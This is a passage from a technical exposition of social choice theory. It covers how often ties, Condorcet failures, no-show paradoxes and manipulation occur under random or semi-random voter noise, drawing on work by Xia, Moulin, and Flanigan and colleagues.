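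The conflict between anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (choosing a single winner) disappears in the same sense. The Borda count, with ties left unbroken, treats all voters alike and all candidates alike at every profile. It violates resolvability only at exact ties, which noise makes rare in large electorates.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, no single-winner rule satisfies both Condorcet consistency and participation at every profile. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced the number of voters to 12 using a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical conditions true. The solver also produced a rule that satisfies both axioms with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the smallest number for which the theorem holds.

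Maximin and Kemeny's rule always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and as hyperplane rules they smoothed-satisfy participation, so Moulin's conflict between the two axioms also disappears in the limit. But *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) shows that no rule can make it disappear quickly. If participation must hold for groups of up to B voters, with B no larger than √n, then under every voting rule the probability that at least one of the two axioms fails is at least a constant times B/√n. This holds for completely random votes and for many sets of distributions from which an adversary can choose. When B is of order √n, the probability of a failure therefore doesn't tend to zero as n grows.

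The proof of Moulin's theorem shows where this rate comes from. We start from a profile and add or remove identical ballots one at a time, choosing them according to the current winner so that certain changes of winner would violate participation. If none of those changes happens, we end at a profile whose Condorcet winner the rule doesn't elect. So participation or Condorcet consistency fails somewhere along the path.

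Xia's proof scales up these paths. A path that adds or removes about √n voters, B at a time, has about √n/B steps, and at least one step must produce a failure. Random noise shifts an election by roughly the same distance, so it lands on a failure with probability of order B/√n.

Whether this is rare enough depends on the cost of a failure. Xia gives the example of a failure that forces everyone to vote again. The cost of a new vote is proportional to n and its probability is at least of order 1/√n, so the expected cost still grows like √n, though each voter's expected share goes to zero. The constant in Xia's bound may also depend exponentially on the number of candidates, so the result doesn't give a useful probability for any particular election.

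### How many voters the general bound requires

The theorems guarantee that failures eventually become rare, but the general bound on the normal approximation gives very little information about electorates of ordinary size, because a bound on a probability is informative only when it is less than one. The bound is smallest when votes are completely random, since the smallest ranking probability p can't exceed 1/m!. Ignoring the constant, it is then (m!)^(13/4)/√n, which is less than one only if n exceeds (m!)^(13/2). This is about 114,000 voters for three candidates, 936 million for four and 33 trillion for five.

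The constants make the requirement much larger. *The multivariate Berry–Esseen theorem with an absolute constant* (Ling, 2026) quotes an explicit factor of 42d^(1/4) + 16, which Martin Raič proved in 2019 for sums of independent vectors in d dimensions. Combining this factor with the 8 from the rescaling step raises the requirement for three candidates to about 19 billion.

Recent work in probability theory gives far better bounds. In November 2026, Ling replaced the dimension-dependent factor with a constant of 980. In the same month, Zhilova's *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets* (2026) proved a bound that uses fourth powers of the lengths instead of cubes and has much smaller constants. For completely random votes, every voter's contribution has the same length after rescaling, and Zhilova's bound becomes 14.81(m! − 1)/√n.

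For completely random votes, the table shows how many voters it takes for each bound on the probability of landing on a given hyperplane to fall below one.

| Bound | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Flanigan and colleagues, without constants | 114,000 | 936 million |
| Flanigan and colleagues, with Raič's factor | 19 billion | 140 trillion |
| Zhilova, with all constants | 5,500 | 116,000 |

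A rule with several hyperplanes needs more voters. Plurality with three candidates has three hyperplanes, so the combined bound is three times as large and the electorate must be nine times as large.

Flanigan and colleagues' one-dimensional argument also yields a better bound on ties than the one they give. Setting the thickness of the slab to zero leaves only the term 1/(p^(3/2)√n), without the factor (m!)^(7/4). Ignoring constants, this term falls below one at 216 voters for three candidates and about 14,000 for four.

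Ties are much rarer than any of these bounds suggest. For plurality with three candidates and completely random votes, the probability of a tie for first place is about 0.73/√n. This is about 0.2 per cent with 114,000 voters, where the general bound has only just fallen below one. The probability is below 1 per cent with 5,400 voters, but the general bound, even without its constants, doesn't reach 1 per cent until the electorate exceeds a billion.

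### When the noise rarely changes a vote

Some of the dependence on p reflects how elections really behave. Flanigan and colleagues consider noise that turns a ranking into each of the other rankings with a small probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With three candidates and p = 1/10,000, each voter changes ranking with probability 0.0005. In an electorate of 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that nobody changes, in which case an initial tie remains under any rule.

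For this kind of noise, if we halve p, we need about twice as many voters to have the same chance of any change at all, but eight times as many for the same guarantee from the general bound. Zhilova's theorem reduces the eight to four. In coordinates that treat all m! rankings alike, the noise has a variance of at least p/n in every direction, so the approximation error is at most 34/(p√n). The gap between two and four may be due to the proof or to particular rules. Later bounds for individual rules show large differences between the rules when drastic changes of opinion are unlikely.

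Real elections provide a separate check, although many in the available collections are small. Xia tested nine rules on 315 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and none of the rules failed participation in more than two of them. In *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020), Xia reports that 1.6 per cent of elections in the PrefLib data were tied under Borda, 2.6 per cent under Copeland's rule and 31.3 per cent under veto. The high figure for veto comes from elections with more candidates than voters. If there are at least two more candidates than voters, at least two candidates receive no vetoes and tie for first place.

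*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds a similar pattern in a large collection of elections. Borda produced ties in 1 per cent of them and the other rules in about 5 per cent. Ties were more common in elections without a Condorcet winner, at 3 per cent for Borda, 16 per cent for plurality and 37 per cent for Copeland's rule.

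## Exact rates at which ties and axiom failures disappear

Under plurality with three candidates and completely random votes, the probability of a two-way tie for first place falls like 1/√n, and the probability of a three-way tie falls like 1/n. The general bound by Flanigan and colleagues can't distinguish these rates, because the error in its normal approximation is of order 1/√n. Lirong Xia developed a method that finds the actual rates, with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor.

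### An adversary who chooses distributions

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* uses a model that Xia's later papers call semi-random. An adversary assigns each voter a distribution over rankings, chosen from a fixed set of distributions. The adversary can coordinate these choices in any way, but the voters then draw their rankings independently. For each number of voters, we ask how likely the adversary can make an event such as a tie.

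Every distribution in the set must give each ranking at least some fixed probability ε > 0, and the set must be closed, meaning that it contains its limit points.

Perturbing a fixed profile is a special case of the semi-random model. If we fix a noise level at which every ranking can turn into every other, the set contains m! distributions, one for each ranking that a voter might start with. The general model also allows sets that favour some candidates. For example, if every distribution in the set makes a the most likely first choice, no assignment can produce a balanced plurality race. Flanigan and colleagues define a smoothed violation by letting the noise become arbitrarily weak, while the semi-random model keeps the minimum probability ε.

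The set often comes from the Mallows model. Each voter has a central ranking and draws any given ranking with probability proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of candidates ordered differently in the two rankings. The adversary chooses the central ranking and a value of φ between some lower limit and 1. Xia points out that a lower limit of zero would bring back worst-case analysis, because the adversary could fix every vote.

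In a large electorate, the vote shares end up close to the average of the assigned distributions. The adversary can bring this average close to any mixture of the distributions in the set. Suppose there are two candidates and two distributions, under which a voter chooses candidate a with probability 0.6 or 0.4. If all 1,000 voters have the first distribution, the probability of a tie is about 3 in 100 billion. If half the voters have each, it is about 2.6 per cent.

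### Writing events as polyhedra

The method describes each event by polyhedra, regions given by linear inequalities. Let x(abc) be the number of voters with the ranking a>b>c, and so on. Candidate a beats b head to head if

x(bac) + x(bca) + x(cba) − x(abc) − x(acb) − x(cab) ≤ −1.

The counts are whole numbers, so "at most −1" means the same as "less than zero". With three candidates, four inequalities describe the elections in which a is the Condorcet winner and has at least as many first places as each rival. Plurality satisfies Condorcet consistency in these elections if it keeps a as a winner. It also satisfies the axiom in every election without a Condorcet winner. These elections form one polyhedron for each possible pattern of wins, losses and ties. The axiom therefore holds on a finite union of polyhedra and fails on another.

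We can describe a voter's gain from staying at home in the same way. A voter with the ranking b>a>c gains by staying at home if a wins with this ballot and b wins without it. Removing one ballot changes each total by a fixed amount, so the second condition is also a list of linear inequalities, with slightly different constants.

The probability of a union of polyhedra is at least that of its most likely polyhedron and at most the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Since the number of polyhedra doesn't grow with n, the union's probability has the same rate as that of its most likely polyhedron.

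### Zero, exponential or a power of n

The constants in the inequalities matter less as the number of voters grows. Replacing them all with zero gives the polyhedron's characteristic cone. For example, the elections in which a leads b by zero or one vote form a strip of constant width, and its characteristic cone is the line where a and b tie.

Let q be the number of vote counts, which is m! for full rankings, and let d be the dimension of the cone. Xia proves that the highest probability the adversary can achieve for landing in the polyhedron has one of three rates:

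- It is zero if no election with n voters lies in the polyhedron.
- It is exponentially small in n if such an election exists but no mixture of the available distributions lies in the cone.
- It is of order n^((d − q)/2) if such an election exists and some mixture lies in the cone.

When the adversary wants to make the event as unlikely as possible, the third case requires every mixture to lie in the cone. This version is useful when close results are desirable, for example when studying whether a single voter has enough influence to make voting worthwhile.

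We can find the exponent by counting points. Random variation moves each vote count by about √n. The q counts must add up to n, so they vary in q − 1 dimensions, and about n^((q−1)/2) possible elections lie within this range of the average. Each has a probability of about n^(−(q−1)/2). The polyhedron contains about n^((d−1)/2) of these elections, so their total probability is about n^((d−q)/2). Each of the q − d dimensions that the cone lacks therefore reduces the probability by a factor of √n. For an exact tie, the number of missing dimensions is the number of independent equations.

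With two candidates, q = 2 and the tie x(ab) = x(ba) is a line, so d = 1 and the rate is n^(−1/2). If each voter tosses a fair coin and n is even, the exact probability is the number of ways to choose n/2 voters from n, divided by 2ⁿ. This is approximately

√(2/(πn)),

or 0.025 for 1,000 voters. With 1,001 voters, a tie is impossible.

A three-way tie under plurality requires two equations, A = B and B = C, where A, B and C are the first-place counts. These equations define a four-dimensional cone in the six-dimensional space of ranking counts, so the probability of a tie shrinks at the rate n^((4−6)/2) = 1/n. If votes are completely random and n is divisible by three, the probability is about 0.83/n. With 999 voters, it is about 0.08 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for any tie for first place.

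### Why a normal approximation is too coarse

With 1,000 voters, an approximation with an error of 1/√n, or about 0.03, can't distinguish a probability of 3 in 100 billion from one of 1 in 1,000. A normal distribution also gives every exact tie a probability of zero, whether the number of voters is odd or even.

Xia bounds the probabilities directly. In the exponential case, the expected sum of the votes lies at a distance proportional to n from the polyhedron, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that the sum of n independent votes is that far from its expected value with only exponentially small probability. The probability of reaching the polyhedron can't shrink faster than exponentially, because every list of ballots has a probability of at least εⁿ, and one list whose sum lies in the polyhedron is enough for a lower bound.

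For the upper bound in the third case, the proof solves the cone's equations for some of the vote counts in terms of the others. Once the others are known, the solved counts can take only a limited number of values, none of them very likely. The lower bound is harder because the polyhedron might contain few whole-number points near the average. The proof constructs enough of these points within a distance of order √n of the average and shows that each has probability at least a constant times n^(−(q−1)/2).

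### Condorcet's paradox

The 2020 paper applied an earlier version of the theorem to Condorcet's paradox, the possibility that majorities form a cycle. Strict inequalities alone describe a cycle in which every contest has a clear winner, so the cone they define has the full dimension q and the exponent is zero. Either the probability of the paradox therefore falls exponentially fast, or the adversary can keep it above some positive constant for infinitely many electorate sizes, which rules out a slow decline like 1/√n.

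The first case applies if no mixture of the available distributions contains a cycle, even when ties count as links. For example, suppose under every distribution in the set, a voter prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, each with probability at least 0.6. A cycle among the three candidates would require a to lose to b or c. With 1,000 voters, the probability of this is at most about 4 in a billion by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the adversary does. If the set allows completely random votes, all contests tie on average and the probability of a cycle doesn't vanish.

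### Anonymity, neutrality and a single winner

No rule can be anonymous and neutral and name a single winner at every profile. These requirements conflict at profiles where some renaming of the candidates leaves the histogram unchanged. Anonymity then requires the same winner before and after the renaming, but neutrality requires the winner to be renamed too, so a candidate whose name changes can't win. If each candidate's name changes under at least one such renaming, no single winner is possible.

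With three candidates, swapping a and b isn't enough for a clash, because c keeps its name and can win. The renaming has to turn a into b, b into c and c into a. This leaves the histogram unchanged only if

x(abc) = x(bca) = x(cab) and x(acb) = x(bac) = x(cba).

These four equations are independent, so the probability falls at the rate n^(−2). For completely random votes and n divisible by three, it is about 9/(π²n²), which is less than one in a million with 999 voters.

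With an even number m of candidates, swapping the candidates in pairs can produce a clash. Each ranking must then have as many votes as the ranking it becomes after the swap, which gives m!/2 equations. The rate is n^(−m!/4), or n^(−6) for four candidates. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* proves that these are the best possible rates for any voting rule when some mixture of the distributions is completely random.

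Ordinary tie-breaking does much worse. Alphabetical order breaks neutrality at every tie for first place, and under positional scoring rules such ties occur at a rate of n^(−1/2). Xia instead proposes breaking ties with the most common ranking among those whose vote count no other ranking shares. In the nine-voter election, where four voters have a>b>c, three have b>c>a and two have c>b>a, a>b>c breaks the tie. The method needs a fallback only if every ranking shares its count with another, which requires at least m!/2 equalities between counts. The resulting failure rate matches the best possible rate for even m. For three candidates, it is n^(−3/2), compared with an optimum of n^(−2).

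Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, went further and proved that a single rule avoids the clash at every profile where any rule can. In a tie, it chooses a candidate whose name stays the same under every renaming that preserves the histogram, if the tied candidates include one. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) credits Xia with this idea of a "fixed-point decision".

The 2022 paper also gives an efficient algorithm for full rankings, and *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2024) studies the same problem for partial rankings and committees.

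Xia cites a theorem of Hervé Moulin that a clash is possible with n voters and m candidates exactly when m is a sum of divisors of n that are greater than one, with repetition allowed. The divisors of nine greater than one are 3 and 9, so nine voters can produce a clash with three candidates but not with four. Allowing partial rankings can make a clash possible for every sufficiently large electorate. This is true of the ballots in the 2021 New York City Democratic mayoral primary, where voters could rank up to five candidates.

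### Ties for first place

A tie among more candidates requires more equations to hold. Under completely random votes, the probability of a k-way tie is of order n^(−(k−1)/2) for positional scoring rules with whole-number weights, instant-runoff voting, Coombs' rule, maximin and Schulze's rule, except at some electorate sizes where such a tie is impossible. Xia proves the same rate for the worst assignment of distributions to voters whenever some mixture of the available distributions is completely random.

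For positional rules, the full result also covers other sets of distributions. If no mixture of the distributions in a set gives at least k candidates the highest score, a k-way tie is exponentially unlikely or impossible. Otherwise, whenever a k-way tie is possible, its probability falls at the same rate as above.

Ranked pairs produces large ties more often. The rule accepts majorities in order of size, so a few majorities of equal size can be accepted in many different orders. If there are enough candidates, the exponent for a k-way tie grows no faster than the logarithm of k.

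Under Copeland's rule, three-way ties don't become rare as the number of voters n grows, because a majority cycle can produce them without any tied pairwise contest. A four-way tie among four candidates requires each to score 1.5, since the six contests award six points in total. This is impossible when n is odd, because no contest can tie. When n is even, each candidate must have a tied contest, so at least two contests must tie, which gives a rate of 1/n.

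These rates bear on how much detail an election law needs. Xia quotes a section of the Alabama Code under which the sheriff draws lots if the "two highest candidates" tie for a county or precinct office. The section doesn't mention three-way ties. In the kind of close plurality race described above, three-way ties are much rarer than two-way ties, but they can still happen in a small precinct.

Xia also ran simulations with four candidates, between 20 and 200 voters, and 100,000 elections for each setting. As the theorem predicts, ties became rarer at a rate of 1/√n under Borda, instant-runoff voting, maximin and ranked pairs, but not under Copeland's rule.

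### Condorcet winners and abstention

We can classify how well a rule satisfies an axiom by applying the theorem to both the elections where the axiom holds and those where it fails. Xia's *The Semi-Random Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* shows that seven outcomes are possible. When the adversary tries to make the axiom fail, the probability that it holds is zero, exponentially small, a negative power of n, bounded away from both zero and one, one minus a negative power of n, exponentially close to one, or exactly one.

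Condorcet consistency under positional scoring rules shows how several of these cases differ. If some mixture has a Condorcet winner who isn't among the candidates with the highest score, the adversary can make the axiom fail with probability exponentially close to one. This adds an exponential rate to the earlier argument about a ball of counterexamples. If every mixture is safe from small changes, the axiom holds with probability exponentially close to one. A mixture is safe if every candidate loses some head-to-head contest, or if one candidate wins every contest and alone has the highest score.

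Between these cases, the result can depend on whether the number of voters is odd or even. Suppose all voters have the following distribution:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| a>b>c | 0.28 |
| b>a>c | 0.28 |
| c>a>b | 0.20 |
| c>b>a | 0.20 |
| a>c>b | 0.02 |
| b>c>a | 0.02 |

Candidate c has 40 per cent of first places on average and usually wins under plurality, but both a and b usually beat c head to head. Candidates a and b are equally likely to beat each other. With 1,000 voters, plurality satisfies the axiom mainly when a and b tie, so that there is no Condorcet winner. This happens about 2.5 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, a and b can't tie, and plurality satisfies the axiom less than 0.02 per cent of the time.

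One of Xia's examples has the wrong rate. In its first distribution, a>b>c and a>c>b have probability 1/4 each and every other ranking has 1/8. In its second, b>c>a has probability 3/8 and every other ranking has 1/8. Xia writes that if three quarters of the voters have the first distribution and the rest have the second, b is the Condorcet winner and a is the plurality winner. But in this mixture a beats both rivals head to head with 56 per cent of the votes. The adversary does best with an equal split, which makes a and b level both on first places and head to head. The probability that plurality satisfies the axiom is then bounded away from both zero and one, not exponentially small as Xia states.

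Whether a rule that eliminates one candidate at a time by points always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists depends on the points used in each round. Baldwin's rule does, because it uses Borda scores, which never put a Condorcet winner last. Instant-runoff voting uses plurality scores and Coombs' rule uses veto scores, which can put a Condorcet winner last, so these rules can eliminate one. With completely random votes, the probability of this doesn't vanish as the number of voters grows.

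A single voter's failures of participation lie in narrow strips along the boundaries between winners, so their cones usually have one dimension fewer than the full space, and the failures disappear at the rate 1/√n. The theorem applies to four or more candidates. With three, maximin is an exception, because *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that it always satisfies a form of participation in which voters judge a tie by the tied candidate they like best. Any other homogeneous rule that satisfies this axiom and always elects Condorcet winners can only choose among maximin's winners.

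The table gives the rates for completely random votes and at least four candidates. Its last column shows how often a Condorcet winner lost in Xia's 315 PrefLib profiles.

| Rule | Tie for first place | Condorcet winner loses | A voter gains by abstaining | Condorcet winner loses in PrefLib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/√n | doesn't vanish | never | 3.2% |
| Borda | 1/√n | doesn't vanish | never | 7.6% |
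| Veto | 1/√n | doesn't vanish | never | 25.8% |
| Instant-runoff | 1/√n | doesn't vanish | 1/√n | 0.3% |
| Maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs | 1/√n | never | 1/√n | 0% |
| Copeland | doesn't vanish | never | 1/√n | 0% |
| Black | – | never | 1/√n | 0% |

Xia concludes that Condorcet consistency is a bigger concern than participation. If both axioms have a fixed positive weight and votes are completely random, rules that always elect the Condorcet winner do better than the other rules in the table once there are enough voters. Two rules with the same rate can still perform very differently. In the PrefLib data, instant-runoff voting failed Condorcet consistency in one profile, while veto failed it in about 80.

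### Coalitions of any size

Xia analyses coalitions using pairs of polyhedra. One contains elections that a wins, the other contains elections that b wins, and the coalition must be able to move the election from the first to the second by changing at most B ballots. When votes are completely random, the probability that such a coalition can manipulate the result is of order B/√n until B reaches about √n, so each additional member adds roughly the same amount to the coalition's chance of success. This holds for positional scoring rules with whole-number weights, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, maximin and Copeland's rule with alphabetical tie-breaking.

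The upper bound has the same rate as Xia and Conitzer's earlier bound for all generalised scoring rules, but it also covers every assignment the adversary can choose. The lower bound was harder to prove. For a single manipulator under instant-runoff voting and most positional rules, the best earlier result guaranteed only a probability of order n^(−67).

The rate is different if the coalition has the harder goal of electing the candidate who currently has the lowest score, under a positional rule other than veto. All m candidates must then be nearly level, so m − 1 score gaps must be small at once. The probability is of order (B/√n)^(m−1). With three candidates, doubling the size of a small coalition therefore roughly quadruples its chance of success, instead of doubling it.

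### Extensions since 2025

Other researchers have applied the theorem to approval ballots, where q is the number of possible sets of approved candidates. *Likelihood of the Existence of Average Justified Representation* (2025) studies how often an election has a committee that meets a standard of fairness to groups of voters. The theorem shows that neither the existence nor the absence of such a committee becomes rare at the critical approval probabilities. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) uses the same approach to find how often different committee rules agree and how often they satisfy axioms.

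In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), the adversary chooses how much each voter values each candidate, and random noise then affects the rankings that voters submit. The paper uses the original values to evaluate the winner, whereas Xia's model uses only the noisy votes to evaluate a rule.

### Fixed candidates and hidden constants

The theorem applies to a fixed number of candidates as the number of voters grows. The constants it leaves out depend on the polyhedron and the set of distributions. For coalitions, as in Xia's result on participation, these constants may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. The inequalities must have whole-number coefficients, which excludes positional rules whose weights have irrational ratios.

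As in the earlier results, the votes must also be independent once the adversary has assigned the distributions.

The minimum probability ε can affect the chance of a tie even in an election with two candidates. Suppose half of 1,000 voters lean towards a and half towards b, and each votes against this leaning with probability ε. If ε is 1/2, the probability of a tie is 2.5 per cent. If ε is 0.001, it is about 47 per cent, because on average only one voter votes against their leaning. The probability of a tie falls at the rate 1/√n in both cases, but with the smaller ε the electorate must be about 250 times as large for a tie to be as unlikely as when ε is 1/2.

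## Why rules differ when noise rarely reverses a ranking

With completely random votes, the probability of a tie falls at the same rate, 1/√n, under plurality, the Borda count, veto and maximin. These rules can differ only in the constants, which can become very large when noise rarely changes a ballot drastically. Flanigan and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic kind of noise. A small shock might make a voter swap two candidates they like almost equally, but it is unlikely to reverse their whole ranking.

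### Counting swaps

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they order differently. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other. For example, a>b>c and b>c>a are at distance 2, because they disagree about a and b and about a and c. With m candidates, a ranking is furthest from its reversal, at a distance of m(m − 1)/2, which is 3 for three candidates and 15 for six.

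Under the Mallows model with noise level φ, a voter ends up with a ranking at distance d from the original one with probability φ^d/Z, where

Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

makes the probabilities add up to one. With φ = 0.1, a voter who starts with a>b>c has these probabilities:

| Distance | Rankings | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a>b>c | 0.819 |
| 1 | b>a>c, a>c>b | 0.082 |
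| 2 | b>c>a, c>a>b | 0.0082 |
| 3 | c>b>a | 0.0008 |

A full reversal has probability φ^(m(m−1)/2)/Z, where Z is close to 1 when φ is small. With six candidates and φ = 0.1, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The general bound on ties depends on this probability, which is the smallest of any ranking. Even ignoring its constants, the bound gives no information until there are about 5 × 10⁴⁵ voters.

Small changes to the starting ranking are much more common. Two neighbouring candidates swap with probability φ/(1 + φ), or 9 per cent at φ = 0.1, however many candidates there are. For two candidates k places apart, the probability is at most kφ^k. With six candidates and φ = 0.1, the first and last change order on about 4 ballots in 100,000.

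### How many voters each rule needs

Flanigan and colleagues use these probabilities to bound the number of voters each rule needs before ties and successful manipulation become unlikely from every starting profile. For manipulation, they consider coalitions of n^p voters, with p below 1/2.

| Rule | To avoid ties | To resist coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | more than order m⁵/φ is enough | more than order (m⁵/φ)^(1/(1−2p)) is enough |
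| Borda | more than order m⁶/φ is enough | more than order (m⁸/φ)^(1/(1−2p)) is enough |
| Veto | at least order 1/φ^(m−2) is necessary | at least order 1/φ^(m−2) is necessary |
| Maximin | at least order 1/(mφ^⌊m/2⌋) is necessary | at least order 1/(mφ^⌊m/4⌋) is necessary |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. (The paper's summary table has 1/(1 − p) in the exponents for plurality and Borda, but its propositions give 1/(1 − 2p). For coalitions of n^0.4 voters, the exponent is 5 instead of about 1.7.)

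Suppose there are six candidates and φ is halved. Under plurality and Borda, doubling the number of voters is enough to keep the same guarantee against ties. The minimum number of voters rises by a factor of 2⁴ = 16 for veto and 2³ = 8 for maximin. Flanigan and colleagues misprint the factor for veto as 32.

The table is less useful for comparing rules at one particular noise level, because it gives a number that suffices for plurality, which may be far too high, and only a minimum for veto, which may be far too low. With six candidates and φ = 0.1, for example, plurality's figure of m⁵/φ is 77,760 and veto's figure of 1/φ^(m−2) is 10,000, but this doesn't show that veto needs fewer votes. To compare the rules directly, we have to look at how ties arise under each one.

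### Why plurality ties break quickly

For any starting profile, we can calculate each candidate's expected number of first places after the noise. We call a candidate weak if this number is below n/(2m), which is half an equal share, and strong otherwise.

Weak candidates almost never win. The m candidates share n first places, so a plurality winner has at least n/m of them, which is at least twice a weak candidate's expected number. By a Chernoff bound, a given weak candidate gets that many with probability at most exp(−n/(6m)). The probability that some weak candidate wins is at most m times this, or about 5 in a trillion with six candidates and 1,000 voters.

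This leaves ties between two strong candidates, a and b. A voter adds 1 to a's lead over b by ranking a first and subtracts 1 by ranking b first. If these happen with probabilities p_a and p_b, the variance of the voter's contribution is

p_a + p_b − (p_a − p_b)².

After the noise is applied, the candidate who starts second on a ballot is φ times as likely to finish first as the candidate who starts first, so no candidate finishes first with probability above 1/(1 + φ). Each ballot therefore adds at least (p_a + p_b)φ/(1 + φ) to the variance of a's lead. Summed over all voters, p_a and p_b give the expected scores of a and b, each at least n/(2m), so the variance of a's lead is at least φn/(2m).

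By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probability that the lead is exactly zero is at most of order 1/σ, where σ is the lead's standard deviation. Here that bound is √(m/(φn)). There are fewer than m² pairs of strong candidates, so the probability that at least one pair ties is at most of order m^(5/2)/√(φn), which is small once n is well above m⁵/φ. To cover coalitions of ρ(n) voters, the proof also has to exclude every lead of up to 2ρ(n), which multiplies the bound by a factor of order ρ(n).

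The Borda proof follows the same plan but gets its variance from a different source. Suppose we know a voter's final ranking of everyone except a. Each possible difference between the Borda scores of a and b then comes from at most one position of a. Moving a by one place changes the Kendall tau distance by one, so a neighbouring position is at least φ times as likely. No score difference can therefore have a probability above 1/(1 + φ), and each voter adds a variance of at least φ/8 to the lead.

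### Why a veto tie can survive

Suppose all n voters put the same two candidates, a and b, in the top two places. No voter ranks either of them last, so they tie under veto. They stay tied if the noise never moves either of them to the bottom of a ballot.

The candidate in place j finishes last with probability φ^(m−j)/(1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)). For the top two places together, this gives

(φ^(m−1) + φ^(m−2))/(1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)) ≤ φ^(m−2).

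The probability that at least one of the n ballots ranks either candidate last is at most nφ^(m−2), so the tie remains with probability at least 1 − nφ^(m−2). With six candidates, φ = 0.1 and 1,000 voters, this lower bound is 1 − 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9. The exact probability that no ballot ranks either candidate last is about 0.906.

About 40 per cent of the voters in this example change their rankings, so the noise is not especially weak. But almost all of these changes leave a and b far from last place.

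Flanigan and colleagues use a similar profile as an example of manipulation, with each of the other candidates last on many ballots. A voter who prefers a to b can then break the tie by moving b to the bottom. Their formal definition doesn't count this as a gain, because voters judge a tie by the tied candidate they like best, which for this voter is already a. The example works with alphabetical tie-breaking if some voters prefer b to a, because a then wins the tie and any of these voters can elect b by moving a to the bottom.

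For maximin, the proof puts a and b half the field apart. With six candidates, a quarter of the voters have each of these rankings:

- b>d>c>a>e>f
- b>f>e>a>c>d
- a>d>c>b>e>f
- a>f>e>b>c>d

Candidates a and b tie head to head and beat everyone else comfortably, so they tie for first place. Noise breaks the tie only if it swaps a and b for more voters in one half of the electorate than in the other. Because a and b are three places apart, at φ = 0.1 noise swaps them for only about 2.6 voters in 1,000.

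We can calculate how often such ties survive under all four rules when φ = 0.1. For plurality, Borda and veto, suppose half the voters start with a first and b second, half with b first and a second, and the other four candidates are last equally often. For maximin, we use the profile above.

| Voters | Plurality | Borda | Maximin | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 26% | 91% |
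| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 4% |

In large electorates, the probability of a tie falls at the rate 1/√n in every column. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 3,000 voters under Borda, 4,800 under plurality, 610,000 under maximin and 16 million under veto. These starting profiles aren't necessarily the worst for each rule, but they show a difference between the rules that isn't visible in the general bound.

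Maximin can also stay open to manipulation by a single voter. Suppose four voters rank the candidates a>x>b>y, four rank them b>y>a>x, one ranks them x>b>y>a and one ranks them y>a>b>x. Candidate b ties with a and x and beats y, so b's worst result is five votes out of ten. Every other candidate loses a contest, so b wins. If the last voter reports a>y>x>b instead, a ties with y, b loses to x, and a wins alone, which the voter prefers. Flanigan and colleagues build a larger version in which other candidates separate these four by at least ⌊m/4⌋ places on every ballot, so low noise rarely changes their order.

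### Sensitivity to a single swap

Flanigan and colleagues conclude that this noise helps most with rules whose outcomes are sensitive to swaps of neighbouring candidates. In the equation of the hyperplane where a and b tie, each ranking's coefficient is its contribution to a's lead over b. Noise can therefore break the tie only by changing some voters' rankings to ones with different coefficients.

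Under Borda, one swap can always change the coefficient, because moving a past any neighbour changes a's score. Under plurality, a swap in the middle of a ballot changes nothing. But candidates who tie to win must together be ranked first on many ballots, and on each of these a single swap can move the candidate out of first place. Under veto, if a and b are in the top two places, every ranking fewer than m − 2 swaps away has the same coefficient of zero. For the head-to-head contest in the maximin example, the nearest ranking with a different coefficient is m/2 swaps away.

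If the nearest ranking that would affect the tie is d swaps away on every ballot, noise turns a given ballot into such a ranking with probability of order φ^d when φ is small. Noise is therefore unlikely to affect the tie unless there are at least about 1/φ^d voters. With six candidates, d is 1 in the plurality and Borda examples, 3 for maximin and 4 for veto.

The definition of a hyperplane rule requires finitely many flat boundaries in histogram space and doesn't depend on d, the distance between rankings. A voter who switches from a>b>c to a>c>b moves the election exactly as far in that space as one who switches to c>b>a. If we shuffled the m! coordinates, every hyperplane rule would still be a hyperplane rule, but Mallows noise would affect it differently.

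A clear winner can survive many swaps even under a rule that is sensitive to them. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) reports experiments that counted how many random swaps it took, in elections without ties, for the original winner's chance of winning to fall below one half. Borda winners usually survived more swaps than plurality winners, even though every swap changes two Borda scores. Under Borda, a random swap is usually about as likely to give a candidate a point as to take one away, so the changes tend to cancel out. They can still easily break an exact tie, because a one-point difference is enough. *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, by Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, examines the worst damage that faulty votes can do and also finds large differences between rules.

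### How much depends on the Mallows model?

The proofs use only a few properties of the noise. The proof for plurality requires that no candidate is almost certain to finish first on a ballot, and the proof for Borda requires that no particular gap between two candidates is almost certain. The negative result for veto requires only that candidates rarely move from the top two places to the bottom, and the one for maximin requires only that they rarely move across half the ranking. Other kinds of noise with these properties would produce similar differences between the rules, provided that they act on each voter independently.

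Noise that makes long moves common gives a different result. Suppose each voter draws a completely random ranking with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps the old one. In the veto example with 1,000 voters, a and b together then receive about 33 last places, and they stay tied only about 7 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent.

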